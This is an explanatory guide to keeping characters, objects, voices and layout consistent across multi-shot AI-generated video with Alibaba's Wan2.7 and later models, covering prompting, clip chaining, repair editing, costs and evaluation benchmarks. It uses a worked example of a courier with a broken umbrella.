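Alibaba says the model keeps quoted lines exactly and makes up its own if the prompt has none. Alibaba documents "No dialogue." as the phrase for preventing speech, but it might silence the whole clip, so the silent shots use "Nobody speaks" instead.

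Prompt rewriting should probably stay off here too, since Alibaba turns it off in all its sample requests for this model and a rewrite could change the labels.

The two umbrella pictures are the riskiest part of this plan because the model may treat them as two umbrellas instead of two states of the same one. If that happens, the user can drop Image 4 and describe the damage in words, as in the text-only version.

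### How failures look

*Aura* (2026), a paper on video with several subjects, explains that a model given more than one reference has to match each identity to its role as well as preserve it. Most published examples of the failures below come from other models, but the signs are worth knowing for Wan2.7 too.

**Exchanged identities.** In a full exchange, the bearded man carries in the umbrella and the young woman stands behind the counter. Partial exchanges are easier to miss. The courier may keep her face but wear the green apron, or the shopkeeper may hold the umbrella. It helps to check the face, clothing, props and actions separately, because any of them can move to the wrong person.

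*LumosX* (2026) shows videos from two research models, SkyReels-A2 and Phantom, in which characters are confused with one another, people are in the wrong positions, and people disappear. Objects and animals can also mix, as *MultiBinder* (2026) reports for a teapot and a cup, and for a cat and a dog.

**One person becomes several.** Two or three similar women in yellow jackets appear together, each resembling one view from the reference. *MultiRef-Compass* calls this identity splitting and found it in SkyReels-V3, an open model. If it happened to the umbrella, an intact umbrella would appear on the counter while the courier holds the broken one. A sensible first fix is to send fewer views.

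The courier matches her photo almost perfectly but looks pasted into the shop. The signs on the *MultiRef-Compass* checklist include halos or cut-out edges, a flat, paper-like body, and light or shadows that don't match the room. A pasted figure may also slide across the background or pass in front of something that should hide it. Some of these signs show only in motion, so a single frame can't rule them out.

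*BindWeave* (2025) describes another version, in which the subject stays static from frame to frame. In its example, several models copied a reference cat straight into the video. This is easier to spot when the prompt describes a definite movement, such as a courier opening an umbrella.

**The wrong voice.** If the shopkeeper's mouth moves during the courier's line, the model has given the line to the wrong person. If the courier speaks with a voice unlike her recording, the model has failed to apply the voice. If nobody's mouth moves, the problem is harder to interpret, because the line may be playing as a voice-over.

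*MultiRef-Compass* checks whether the right person speaks and whether the voice fits that person's apparent gender. A video that swapped two women's voices could therefore pass its speaker check, so a user would have to compare each voice with its reference recording by ear.

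## Making a story longer than one clip

The courier's delivery fits into 15 seconds, but a one-minute story needs at least four clips. Suppose the shopkeeper then tapes up the umbrella, the courier carries it through the rain, and her customer opens it at the door. The model generates each new clip separately, so the only information it has about the earlier ones is what the user supplies.

A user can draw the shots in advance as a storyboard, specify the first and last frames of each clip, or give the model an existing clip to continue. With any of these methods, it helps to join clips where the story would cut anyway, because viewers expect the picture to change there and no movement has to continue from one clip to the next.

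### Drawing the shots first

Wan2.7-Image, Alibaba's model for still pictures, accepts up to nine images and returns up to twelve in one batch. For a one-minute story, that allows twelve shots of 5 seconds each:

1. Collect or generate pictures of the characters, props and places.
2. Ask for a series with one image per planned shot, and describe the shots in order.
3. Compare the stills with one another and regenerate any that don't match.
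4. Send each still to the image-to-video model as a first frame, with a prompt for the movement, camera and speech.
5. Download the clips and join them in editing software.

Alibaba has explained how this model keeps a series of images consistent, but it hasn't done so for the video models. According to *Wan-Image*, attention runs across all the images in a series while the model generates them, much as it runs across shots in MultiShotMaster. A language model also rewrites the request as a list with one entry per image. If the user supplies references, the language model separates what should stay the same from what should change. The courier's face and yellow jacket would stay the same, while the street, the counter and the customer's door would change.

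In Alibaba's own human evaluation, about 80% of image series passed. Generating more images in a batch lowers the resolution of each one, and a separate program then enlarges and sharpens them. One of its modes protects identity, while another repairs errors but alters more, so small details like the umbrella's handle are worth checking in the finished stills.

This method passes nothing directly from one clip to the next. The clips match because their opening images match, but *Mise-en-Video* objects that each can drift once the movement starts. The reference-to-video model can limit this drift because it accepts a first frame in addition to its five references, so the user can send the same character sheet and voice recording with every still. Errors also don't build up across clips, because each clip starts from its own still. In one benchmark, a storyboard pipeline rivaled Wan2.7's own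 multi-shot generation.

### Fixing where a clip begins and ends

First- and last-frame control is useful when something has to change during a clip. One example in Alibaba Cloud's *Image-to-video 2.7* starts with a whole pumpkin and ends with an open one with a rabbit inside. Similarly, the courier's umbrella could be intact in the first image and broken in the last.

1. Prepare the two images at the same size. The model takes the video's proportions from its input and adjusts them slightly, so mismatched stills can produce clips that don't fit together.
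2. Send them as the first and last frame, with a prompt for what happens in between.
3. Add a soundtrack if there is one. Otherwise the model generates the sound.
4. Start the next clip from the same closing image if the shot continues, or from a new image if the story cuts.

When two clips share an image, the picture matches at the join, but a still doesn't record speed or direction. If the courier is striding at the end of one clip, she may set off slowly in the next, or on the wrong foot. The images at the start and end of a clip also don't determine what happens between them, so the umbrella could break, mend itself and break again.

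### Continuing an existing clip

A continuation starts from moving video instead of a still. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan image-to-video API reference* sets out the limits:

1. Save the end of the finished clip as a file of 2 to 10 seconds. A 15-second clip is too long to send whole.
2. Write a prompt for what happens next, and add a closing image if the clip has to end in a particular way.
3. Set the duration to the total, including the old footage. With 3 seconds of input and a duration of 15, the model adds 12 new seconds.
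4. Remove the overlap when joining the files, because the output contains the input clip.

Because of the overlap, a minute of video takes five generations instead of four. A 15-second first clip and three continuations, each adding 12 new seconds, total only 51 seconds. A longer input might give the model more to work from, but it leaves less room for new material. With 10 seconds of input, each continuation adds only 5 seconds, so a minute takes ten generations.

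The advantage is that the input clip shows how fast people are moving and where the camera is heading. In its launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud claims that setting the end frame ensures smooth transitions and prevents an abrupt "braking" effect. It gives no test results for this and doesn't explain in its manual how much of the input clip the model uses.

Continuation doesn't accept character references or a sound file. If the shopkeeper is off screen during the 3 seconds that the user sends, the model must recreate him from the prompt alone when he returns. The courier's voice may also change, since the user can't attach a recording and Alibaba doesn't promise that the old voice carries over.

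| Method | What the new clip receives | What can drift |
|---|---|---|
| Storyboard | One still that matches the others | Anything the still doesn't show; voices, unless the user supplies recordings |
| First and last frame | Two stills | Events between them; speed and direction at the join |
| Continuation | 2–10 seconds of video, with an end frame if wanted | People and objects off screen in those seconds; voices |

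Drift can also build up along a chain of clips. If each join shifts a face by a random amount of typical size $\sigma$, the typical shift after $n$ joins is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or $2\sigma$ after four. If every join shifts it the same way, for instance by making the colors a little stronger, the total is $n\sigma$. Clips that each start from the storyboard stay at about $\sigma$. This model is rough, but it gives a reason to return to the original references now and then.

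A mix of storyboard stills and continuation makes sense for the courier's story. The scene changes at the shop door, in the street and at the customer's house, so each new scene can start from a storyboard still with references. The overlap that continuation requires is justified only where an action runs past the end of a clip.

### What happened when researchers chained clips

*WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Wan 2.7 over several turns. The benchmark is for interactive worlds, in which a user starts with a scene and then gives a series of instructions. An instruction may move the camera, make a character act, change the surroundings or switch the point of view. The 289 cases contain 1,058 turns, an average of 3.7 per case.

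For Wan 2.7 and eight other models that take text instructions, the researchers generated each later clip from the previous clip's last frame and a prompt that combined the scene description with the new instruction. This is the most limited form of chaining, since only one image passes between clips. The test didn't use character references or Wan2.7's own continuation function, so a careful user may be able to get better results.

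The scores below run from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Wan 2.7 | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 1.5 | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject stays the same | 88.7 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| Scene matches when the camera returns | 71.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Videos without unexpected cuts | 65.6 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| All eight consistency measures | 75.8 | 83.9 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Requested events happen | 84.0 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 62.9 |

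Wan 2.7 came last of the nine on overall consistency. It came seventh on keeping the subject the same, but the scores were close, from 86.7 to 92.4. Half of that measure compares each frame with the one before it, and a face that changes slowly will pass every time. The other half compares each frame with the first and is better at catching drift. The combined score can therefore be high even when the person has visibly changed by the end.

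Only 65.6% of Wan 2.7's videos had no unexpected cuts, the lowest share of the nine models. The share was 92.4% on the 158 cases about moving through a scene, which implies that only about a third of the remaining videos had none. Those remaining cases ask for actions, events and changes of viewpoint. A prompt full of events probably leads the model to generate several shots, so adding "Generate single shot." to the prompt may help when chaining clips.

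These cuts account for about half of Wan 2.7's gap to the average. Without that measure it would still be last, with 77.2, but three other models would be within about a point of it. Its clips also contained the most movement. A nearly still picture has little chance to drift, and across all 20 models in the benchmark, those with more movement tended to score lower on consistency ($r = -0.56$).

Wan 2.7 was much better at following the story than at keeping the setting consistent. It scored highest for making requested events happen and second highest for characters' actions. Most models got worse at both as the chains grew longer, but Ying and colleagues report that Wan 2.7 and Kling 3.0 remained stable.

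Six of the nine researchers work at Meituan, whose LongCat-Video ranked first in subject consistency and second in overall consistency. The scoring is automatic and the code is public, which limits favoritism. The researchers also checked their scores against people's choices, but the questions they list cover spatial consistency, not whether the subject stays the same. One passage describes Wan 2.7 as having open weights, but the paper's own table lists it as available only through an API.

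### Repairing a shot instead of generating it again

When one thing is wrong in an otherwise good clip, the editing model can change it by instruction:

1. Cut out the faulty shot. The model accepts 2 to 10 seconds, so a 15-second clip has to be divided anyway.
2. Write what should change and what should stay.
3. Add a reference image for anything that words can't describe exactly. Alibaba Cloud's editing guide allows four, while the older API reference allows three.
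4. Choose "origin" as the audio setting to keep the existing sound, unless the repair changes what someone says.
5. Leave the duration unset, because a shorter value cuts off the end.
6. Put the repaired shot back between its neighbors and watch all three together.

The following instructions adapt Alibaba's examples to the courier:

| Fault | Instruction | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
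| Her jacket is the wrong color | "Replace the courier's jacket with the jacket in the image. Keep everything else the same." | Face, hands, umbrella |
| She says the wrong line | "Keep the courier's voice and tone. Change her line to: 'It was fine outside.'" | Voice, lips, rain and room noise |
| The shop looks different | "Keep the courier's actions the same. Change the background to the shop in the image." | Light on her face, edges of her body, position of the door |

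Alibaba Cloud advertises "localized and global editing" on its *wan2.7-videoedit* product page, but the guide describes no way to mark the area that should change. Alibaba's older Wan2.1 editor has masks for this. The new one works from instructions, which are easier to write but don't lock the rest of the picture. Several of Alibaba's examples include "Keep everything else the same", which is sensible to include, but the model may not follow it fully.

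Sound can change as well. By default, the model may generate new audio if the prompt describes sound, and Alibaba Cloud guarantees the original audio only under the "origin" setting. That setting can't be used to add a new line of dialogue, so the sound of the rain behind the courier could change along with her words. Alibaba claims that the model matches lip movements to the new line and preserves the speaker's voice, but publishes no figures for either.

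A repair can also create a new mismatch. If the user warms up the light in shot 4 and leaves shots 3 and 5 alone, the edited shot may look better by itself but worse in the sequence. Changing the camera movement is even riskier, because a camera that circles the courier will reveal walls that the original shot never showed.

Alibaba bills both the input and the output of an edit, so a 3-second repair is billed as 6 seconds. If editing and generation have the same price per second, repairing a shot shorter than 7.5 seconds is cheaper than regenerating a 15-second clip. Repairing the shot also keeps the other shots in the clip, which a new generation would replace.

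### What a minute costs

At Alibaba Cloud's Beijing prices, text-to-video and reference-to-video cost the same per second. If image-to-video costs no more, a minute of video would cost 36 yuan at 720p or 60 yuan at 1080p, provided that no clip has to be regenerated.

That rarely happens. If each of four clips is usable half the time, all four succeed at the first attempt in about 6% of projects ($0.5^4 = 0.0625$). Each clip takes two attempts on average, so the user pays for eight clips, or 120 seconds of footage. About one project in nine needs twelve attempts or more, which means at least 180 seconds. The same success rate gives these averages for the different methods:

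| Method for one minute | Billed seconds if all goes well | Expected billed seconds | Expected cost, 720p | Expected cost, 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate 15-second clips | 60 | 120 | 72 yuan | 120 yuan |
| Continuation with 3-second inputs | 72 | 144 | 86 yuan | 144 yuan |
| Continuation with 10-second inputs | 150 | 300 | 180 yuan | 300 yuan |

Continuation costs more because Alibaba charges for the full output, including the old footage. It can also require more rework, which the table doesn't show. If the user notices a fault in the second clip after finishing the fourth, the third and fourth clips have inherited it and may need replacing too. With a storyboard, only the second clip needs replacing.

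The storyboard costs little. At Alibaba Cloud's Beijing price of 0.2 yuan per image, twelve stills cost 2.4 yuan, the same as 4 seconds of 720p video. A user could draw the whole story ten times for less than the price of one minute of video, so the stills are the best place to settle faces, clothes and layout.

Shorter clips also make failures cheaper. If each shot again has an 80% chance of working, a minute made of three-shot clips takes about 117 seconds of paid footage ($60/0.8^3$). Generating the same twelve shots one at a time takes 75 seconds ($60/0.8$). But generating shots separately gives up whatever consistency Wan2.7 achieves by handling several in one request, so it is most attractive when good stills already exist.

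### How much of this is one pipeline

Alibaba's phrase "single cohesive system" is fair for some steps. One request can produce several shots with sound, and a continuation request returns the old and new footage in one file. The reference-to-video model can also take a storyboard grid directly as input.

In the documented workflow, users have to do the work between requests themselves. They divide the script into clips, choose a model for each task, transfer the stills from the image model to the video model, and resend the same references. For a continuation, if the last clip is longer than 10 seconds, they trim it, and they later remove the overlap. They also have to save every result within 24 hours, compare the clips and join them.

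Music is another manual step. If no soundtrack is supplied, Wan2.7 may generate different music for each of the four clips, and each piece would stop where its clip ends. It is safer to ask for no music and add a single track to the finished one-minute video.

A developer could automate most of the transfers between models, since the models use similar requests and common file formats. Someone would still have to judge whether a character is recognizably the same person from one clip to the next. Wan2.7-Video is closer to a set of compatible tools than to a single pipeline, and consistency is most at risk when work passes from one tool to another.

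### What Wan3.0 and HappyWan change

Alibaba's later models reduce the number of joins. Wan3.0 officially launched on 24 August 2026 and generates up to 30 seconds at a time, according to *阿里巴巴推出视频大模型Wan3.0* (文少, 2026). It also accepts Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF and Markdown files, so users can supply a script as a document. At launch, Alibaba charged 0.42 yuan per second at 720p after a 30% discount, which implies a regular price of 0.6 yuan, the same as Wan2.7's.

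Business customers who tested Wan3.0 described its characters, props, sound and spatial relations as highly consistent. Their example was a 30-second car chase that supposedly needed no repeated attempts. The article names none of these customers and gives no success rate, so their praise is closer to a company claim than a test result.

A one-minute story needs only two 30-second Wan3.0 clips and one join, but any savings depend on how often the longer clips succeed. If half are usable, the expected amount of generated footage is again 120 seconds. If a 30-second clip fails whenever either half would have failed as a 15-second clip, only a quarter are usable and the expected amount rises to 240 seconds. Longer clips save money only if the model makes fewer mistakes per second.

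IT之家's *阿里巴巴推出AI视频生成模型HappyWan* (2026), dated 8 December, reproduces Alibaba's description of HappyWan, a new model built on the work behind Wan and another Alibaba model, HappyHorse. HappyWan goes further, generating up to 45 seconds at once, which Alibaba calls the longest in the world, and accepting up to 70 references: 50 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files. Prices start at 0.3 yuan per second. The launch notice in 第一财经's *阿里巴巴新一代视频生成大模型HappyWan正式发布* (2026) gives the same length and number of references.

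With that many references, five characters would no longer fill every slot, leaving room for the shop and both states of the umbrella. Alibaba also says users can change a shot or action at a given timestamp without affecting the rest, which would remove the cutting and rejoining that a Wan2.7 repair requires.

More references also give a model more chances to copy the wrong thing. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for video and sound made from mixed references, compared five leading systems on 380 tasks with two to ten references each. An AI judge compared pairs of results and agreed with people about 86% of the time. A recurring failure was reproducing a reference instead of using it as instructed. For example, a system given a video only for its movements might also copy the original performers and setting. No task had more than ten references, so the results don't show how well any model handles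 the 70 that HappyWan accepts.

Alibaba's description of HappyWan is inconsistent about whether characters keep their positions between shots. Alibaba first says that people's appearance, clothing and relative positions stay stable from shot to shot, but later concedes that spatial consistency and characters' positions after a cut still need improvement. Eight months after Wan2.7, it still advises users to supply sketches, position diagrams or rough 3D previews. The concession is more believable than the initial claim, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own launch material.

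## How to check whether a finished sequence is consistent

A viewer can check a 15-second clip by eye in about ten minutes. Benchmarks automate the same checks because they have to score thousands of clips, but automated checks miss some things a viewer would notice.

### Checking by eye

For the courier's delivery, with its five shots and its breaking umbrella, the procedure goes like this:

1. Watch the clip once at normal speed, with sound, and note anything that looks or sounds wrong.
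2. Count the shots. The script asks for five, so there should be four cuts, at about 3, 6, 9 and 12 seconds. If a shot is missing, count every check that depends on it as failed.
3. Save a still from the middle of each shot. If something changes during the shot, take the last frame instead. In shot 3, that frame should show the broken umbrella.
4. Choose the first clear view of each person, object and place as the standard for later views.
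5. Go through the cuts one by one, using the table below.
6. Listen to the spoken lines again without the picture.
7. Compare the order of events with the script, and look for actions that happen twice.

The first clear view of a character may not be their first appearance. The courier first appears as a small figure in a wide shot of a rainy street, so shot 2 is a better standard for checking her face in later shots. *GroundShot* (Lai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a generation system based on the observation that viewers remember the first clear view of a character and judge later ones against it.

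| Check | What should match | What isn't a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Face, hair, build, apparent age | A new angle or expression |
| Clothing | Yellow jacket, black shoulder bag | A color shift caused by different light |
| Layout | Door on the left, counter on the right | A new wall coming into view when the camera turns |
| Object state | Umbrella whole in shots 1 and 2, broken in shots 4 and 5 | The break in shot 3, which the script asks for |
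| Screen direction | The courier keeps facing the counter | A turn that the viewer sees her make |
| Eyelines | She looks right toward the shopkeeper, and he looks left toward her | A character looking at something else |
| Voice | Both of her lines sound like the same woman | A quieter or sadder delivery |

Screen direction depends on a film convention called the 180-degree rule, which uses an imaginary line between the courier and the shopkeeper. If the camera stays on one side of the line, she faces right in every shot and he faces left. If it crosses the line at a cut, they both flip, and she may seem to have turned away from him. An eyeline match applies the same idea to where people look. When the video cuts from her face to his, they should seem to be looking at each other. Filmmakers sometimes break these conventions on purpose, so whether a flip is a mistake depends on the script.

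Some checks won't apply. If two shots share no characters, for example, there are no faces to compare, so "not applicable" is more accurate than "pass".

### Finding the cuts automatically

An automated check also starts with the cuts. If the program misses one, it treats two shots as one and never compares them.

Huang and colleagues tested several detectors on 150 generated videos with 135 hand-marked transitions. They used the F1 score, which penalizes missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect result. PySceneDetect, a free tool, scored 0.70 on hard cuts and 0 on gradual transitions, because it labels every transition a hard cut. TransNet V2, a neural network that many benchmarks rely on, scored 0.87 and 0.38. The researchers' own combination of two newer detectors and a model judge scored 0.95 and 0.86. A script that uses only hard cuts, like the courier's, is therefore easier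 to check automatically.

Wei and colleagues use TransNet V2 to divide the video into shots, then have an AI model check the result. The model can merge or split shots in up to two rounds of corrections. If the number of shots is still wrong, it matches the shots to the script and discards any that don't fit.

### Turning pictures into numbers

To compare the courier in two shots, a program finds her in each, cuts out that part of the picture and passes it to a neural network. The network returns a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes what it has learned to notice. Similar pictures should give vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

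$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is $24/(5\times5)=0.96$. Real feature vectors have hundreds of numbers.

The choice of network determines which differences affect the score. Wei and colleagues use DINOv2 to compare general appearance and ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to compare faces. For backgrounds, they erase the people and use CLIP to compare what remains. They set negative similarities to zero and average the rest over pairs of shots. Cartoon faces need a different network, so *MSVBench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one for realistic faces and another for animated faces.

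An average similarity score can hide a failed cut, so the lowest score should be reported beside it. If a clip has three cuts that score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.74, and the pass mark is 0.80, the clip passes with an average of 0.85 even though the third cut fails. No pass mark works for every clip, because a turned head or a wider shot can lower the similarity for the same person. The lowest score is most useful for deciding which cut to look at first.

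Comparing only neighboring shots can miss slow drift, just as comparing only neighboring frames can. If each of the three cuts turns the vector by 20 degrees in the same direction, every neighboring pair scores about 0.94, but the first and last shots are 60 degrees apart and score only 0.50.

### The umbrella that mends itself

Suppose the umbrella is closed and whole again in shot 4. A viewer who has just watched the ribs snap will notice the mistake immediately, but the shot may still pass a similarity check because the umbrella looks almost exactly as it did in shots 1 and 2. The scripted broken umbrella would probably score lower.

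*CaT-Movie* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses two yes/no questions to check whether the requested change happens in its shot and whether it still holds when the object returns. For the courier, the questions would be "Do two ribs break in shot 3?" and "Are they still broken in shot 4?"

The results also show that preserving changes from shot to shot is a separate ability from preserving faces. When the older Wan2.2 generated every shot separately from a detailed prompt, it passed 70% of the checks on whether changes persisted but only 23% of the checks on characters. This is probably because the prompts could describe each change but could not specify an exact face.

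### Checking voices and words

Voices can be compared in the same way as faces. Wei and colleagues separate speech from music and other sounds, turn the speech in each shot into a vector that represents the speaker's timbre, and calculate the cosine similarity between the vectors. The courier's two lines total only seven words, which is little speech to compare, so listening is safer here.

To check the words, a speech recognition program transcribes the clip, and another program compares the transcript with the script. The word error rate is

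$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of words replaced by others, $D$ the number missing, $I$ the number added, and $N$ the number of words in the script. If "It was fine outside" comes out as "It was nice outside", the rate is 1/4, or 0.25.

The rate can exceed 1 because a video can contain any amount of extra speech. If the courier says "One red umbrella" and adds four words of her own, the rate is 4/3, or about 1.33. Wei and colleagues tested one system that added sound to silent video, and its rate was 7.55. They convert the rate to a score of $1-\min(\text{WER},1)$, so any rate of 1 or more scores zero.

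Word error rate doesn't measure who spoke, so it is still 0 if the shopkeeper says the courier's line word for word. Mistakes by the speech recognition program also count as errors in the video.

### Asking a model judge

Benchmarks use a model judge for checks that have no obvious formula, such as whether the story makes sense. The judge is an AI model that takes in the video, or a sample of its frames, and answers questions about it.

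Asking a judge fixed questions works better than asking it for an overall score. Wei and colleagues measured how well each approach agreed with expert opinion using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For narrative coherence, the correlation was 0.600 when the judge gave a score directly and 0.850 when it answered questions prepared for each script. For layout across shots, the correlation rose from 0.429 to 0.767 once the judge could also use tools that locate objects and body positions. The exact values are uncertain because they come from rankings of only ten systems, but the improvements are large.

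A user can do the same with any AI model that accepts video. Specific questions, such as "Is the door on the left in shots 2, 4 and 5?" and "Does the shopkeeper offer the tape after the umbrella breaks?", are better than "Is this video consistent?"

Judges still make mistakes. Lu and colleagues compared their judge's answers with 557 answers that human reviewers had settled, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. The judge scored 0.70, while the human annotators' original answers scored 0.85. The judge did worst when the camera turned to show a side of the room that viewers hadn't seen. A single earlier shot may not be enough to tell whether an unfamiliar wall belongs to the same room.

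The judge was still more useful than similarity alone. On the same labels, similarity from the video network ViCLIP had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.70. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen good example above a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

A judge can also be good at ranking models but unreliable on a particular clip. When Huang and colleagues replaced their judge with one from a different model family, the ranking of 14 systems barely changed (correlation 0.996). But on individual videos, the original judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.46 for recurring people and objects and 0.39 for backgrounds. Someone checking one clip should use the judge's answers to decide which parts to inspect themselves.

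### PersonaShot and continuity beyond looks

*PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, gives the fullest account of continuity beyond appearance. It has about 1,000 multi-shot segments taken from existing footage, averaging 5.3 shots each. Video generators receive descriptions of these segments, and 16 metrics score the results on visual quality and consistency, physical continuity, emotion and film grammar.

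Object-state persistence, one of the physical metrics, measures whether an object's condition changes for a reason within the story or resets at a cut, as the mended umbrella does. Other physical metrics cover the positions and relative sizes of people and objects. For film grammar, the benchmark checks the 180-degree rule by comparing which way characters face before and after a cut. It checks eyelines only where the video cuts back and forth between people.

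Wang and colleagues warn that general-purpose models used as judges tend to mistake good-looking video for correctly structured video. They therefore trained smaller models to reproduce a large model's example judgments, with separate evaluators for physical continuity, emotion and film grammar.

The main finding is that good-looking videos can still reset physical and emotional states at cuts. ShotStream, a research system, had the highest visual fidelity score (0.994) among systems given shot-by-shot prompts, but scored only 0.573 for object-state persistence. Seedance scored 0.981 for visual fidelity and 0.928 for object-state persistence, so a system can do well on both. Averaged over all systems, visual scores fell from 0.780 within shots to 0.580 across them, and emotion scores fell from 0.700 to 0.350. Part of these drops may come from the scoring, because the within-shot and cross-shot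 scores use different metrics. In the courier's scene, an emotional reset would be a cheerful smile in shot 4, three seconds after her umbrella breaks.

The benchmark results also support writing an object's condition into the prompt. When the researchers halved the length of the prompts for one model, LTX-2, its physical continuity score fell from 0.786 to 0.409. Its film grammar score fell much less, from 0.744 to 0.634.

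To validate the metrics, ten experts rated 25 generated sequences, with four experts per sequence. The metrics' scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.75 for physical continuity, 0.69 for emotion, 0.73 for film grammar and 0.78 overall. That is decent agreement, but with only 25 sequences, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.86 by a standard approximation.

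The rankings are also somewhat unstable. In the main results, Seedance beat LTX-2.3 by 0.766 to 0.636 when each system received one prompt for the whole video. In a smaller appendix test of 100 sequences per model, a system labeled LTX-2 beat Seedance by 0.684 to 0.665.

**PersonaShot did not test Wan2.7.** The closest system it tested was a pipeline that combined the storyboard method STAGE with Wan2.2. The benchmark is useful here because it lists what to check and shows that visual quality is a poor guide to the other items on that list. It does not measure whether a character's voice stays the same from shot to shot.

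### Why a still picture can score well

Missing cuts can raise a consistency score, and so can a lack of movement, since two identical frames have a cosine similarity of 1. Shi and colleagues included two systems, StoryAdapter and StoryDiffusion, whose videos hardly moved. Here they are beside Google's Veo 3.1:

| Measure | StoryAdapter | StoryDiffusion | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of motion | 0.47 | 0.52 | 34.80 |
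| Style consistency (0–1) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Relative size consistency (0–1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| People's rating of consistency (out of 5) | 1.77 | 1.80 | 3.68 |

The nearly still videos scored about as well as Veo's on automatic measures of style and size, but people rated their consistency about half as high. A model's ratings of clothing did show a gap, with StoryAdapter scoring 0.78 out of 5 and Veo 3.66.

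A video can also contain motion but avoid the difficulty of staying consistent across camera views by repeating the same view after every cut. Lu and colleagues found that StoryMem, a system that reuses earlier frames, repeated the framing at 114 of 674 cuts where the script called for a new setup. Its videos scored 8.4 points higher on ViCLIP similarity than the real films that the scripts came from. Real films change the camera position, which lowers their similarity scores.

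Lu and colleagues therefore give credit for consistency across such a cut only if the video actually switches to the new view. Without this rule, StoryMem would have led every other system on consistency by at least 15.3 points. Removing that lead helps the researchers' own system, but the reasoning behind the rule is sound.

A consistency score needs a few other measurements beside it:

- **Shots produced.** Hailuo 2.3 scored 92.5 out of 100 for keeping people and objects the same in Huang and colleagues' test, but only 16.8% of its videos had the two shots needed for a comparison. Seedance 2.0 scored 94.1 with all its videos included.
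- **Motion within shots.** The program should measure each shot separately, because a cut changes the whole picture and would otherwise look like a burst of movement.
- **New camera views.** These matter wherever the script asks for a different angle, distance or place.
- **A match with the description.** A courier who wears the same blue jacket in every shot is consistent but wrong. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EntityBench*, compare only appearances that match the script, and count the others as zero.

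It is best to keep the share of usable videos separate from the consistency score. In Huang and colleagues' test, Veo 3.1 produced shots that could be compared for 82.6% of scripts and scored 88.7 for background consistency on those. MultiShotMaster produced such shots for 99.4% of scripts and scored 73.3. Multiplying the two figures gives about 73 for each system, which hides that Veo needs to produce the requested shots more often, while MultiShotMaster needs to keep its backgrounds more consistent.

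## Benchmark results for multi-shot video made from text

Wan2.7's text-to-video model ranked second of five models in one benchmark of multi-shot video and sixth of nine in another. In both, it kept appearances about as consistent as its competitors did, but timed its sound poorly. The results conflict on whether characters say their lines.

### Scripts of two to fifteen shots

MSAVBench, which Wei and colleagues published in May 2026, has 286 prompts covering 2,198 shots in total. Each prompt describes 2 to 15 shots, averaging 7.7. The genres include action, drama, tutorials and advertising, and about a third of the scenes are fantastical or impossible, such as a frozen tropical desert. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote 2,200 scripts from random combinations of theme, subject, setting and style, and six specialists kept 13% of them.

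Each script describes the whole video first and then each shot, with timestamps. Videos are 15 seconds long by default, which leaves about two seconds per shot in an average script and one second in a 15-shot script.

The researchers group their measures into 11 dimensions and average them. They then multiply the result by the share of requested shots that the video contains, so a system can't gain by skipping difficult shots.

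Alibaba has a clear interest in this test. Ten of the 23 researchers, including the project leader, work at Tongyi Lab, which developed Wan2.7. Alibaba also makes HappyHorse, another system tested, and Qwen3.5, the model used to judge the visuals. The scripts have the same structure as Alibaba's prompt formula, which may suit Wan2.7. But a competitor, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, came first, and the prompts and code are public.

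The benchmark covers 19 systems, 16 of them working from text alone. These are the results for the five closed ones. Scores run from 0 to 1 unless the table gives another scale:

| Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Wan2.7 | Kling 3.0 | HappyHorse | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (0–100) | 75.92 | 72.26 | 72.25 | 71.89 | 71.19 |
| Narrative coherence | 0.816 | 0.822 | 0.796 | 0.825 | 0.852 |
| Appearance across shots | 0.808 | 0.803 | 0.856 | 0.790 | 0.808 |
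| Layout across shots | 0.809 | 0.680 | 0.741 | 0.632 | 0.717 |
| Voice across shots | 0.573 | 0.641 | 0.657 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| Sound attribution | 0.578 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.579 | 0.568 |
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Camera instructions | 0.801 | 0.617 | 0.846 | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Wan2.7 ranks second, tied with Kling 3.0. Kling kept appearance, layout and voices more consistent and followed camera instructions far more closely. Wan2.7 probably matched Kling's overall score by producing more of the requested shots. In averages recalculated from the published scores, Kling leads by roughly 1.5 to 3 points before the multiplier for missing shots is applied, depending on how prompts without dialogue or on-screen text are counted.

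Wan2.7 came fourth of the five on appearance and layout across shots, the two measures closest to Alibaba's claim about multi-shot consistency. The appearance score combines people, backgrounds, style, lighting and color, and Wei and colleagues don't publish a separate figure for people. Consistent colors could therefore offset a changing face in the score.

Narrative coherence scores barely separate the systems. All 16 scored between 0.745 and 0.852, with Wan2.7 at 0.822. JavisDiT++, an open system with the third-lowest overall score, got 0.818, slightly more than Seedance. The researchers generated its shots one at a time and joined them in script order, so the main events came in the right order whatever the shots looked like. The measure ranked systems much as experts did, but Wan2.7's result is weak support for Alibaba's claim to have addressed gaps in narrative coherence.

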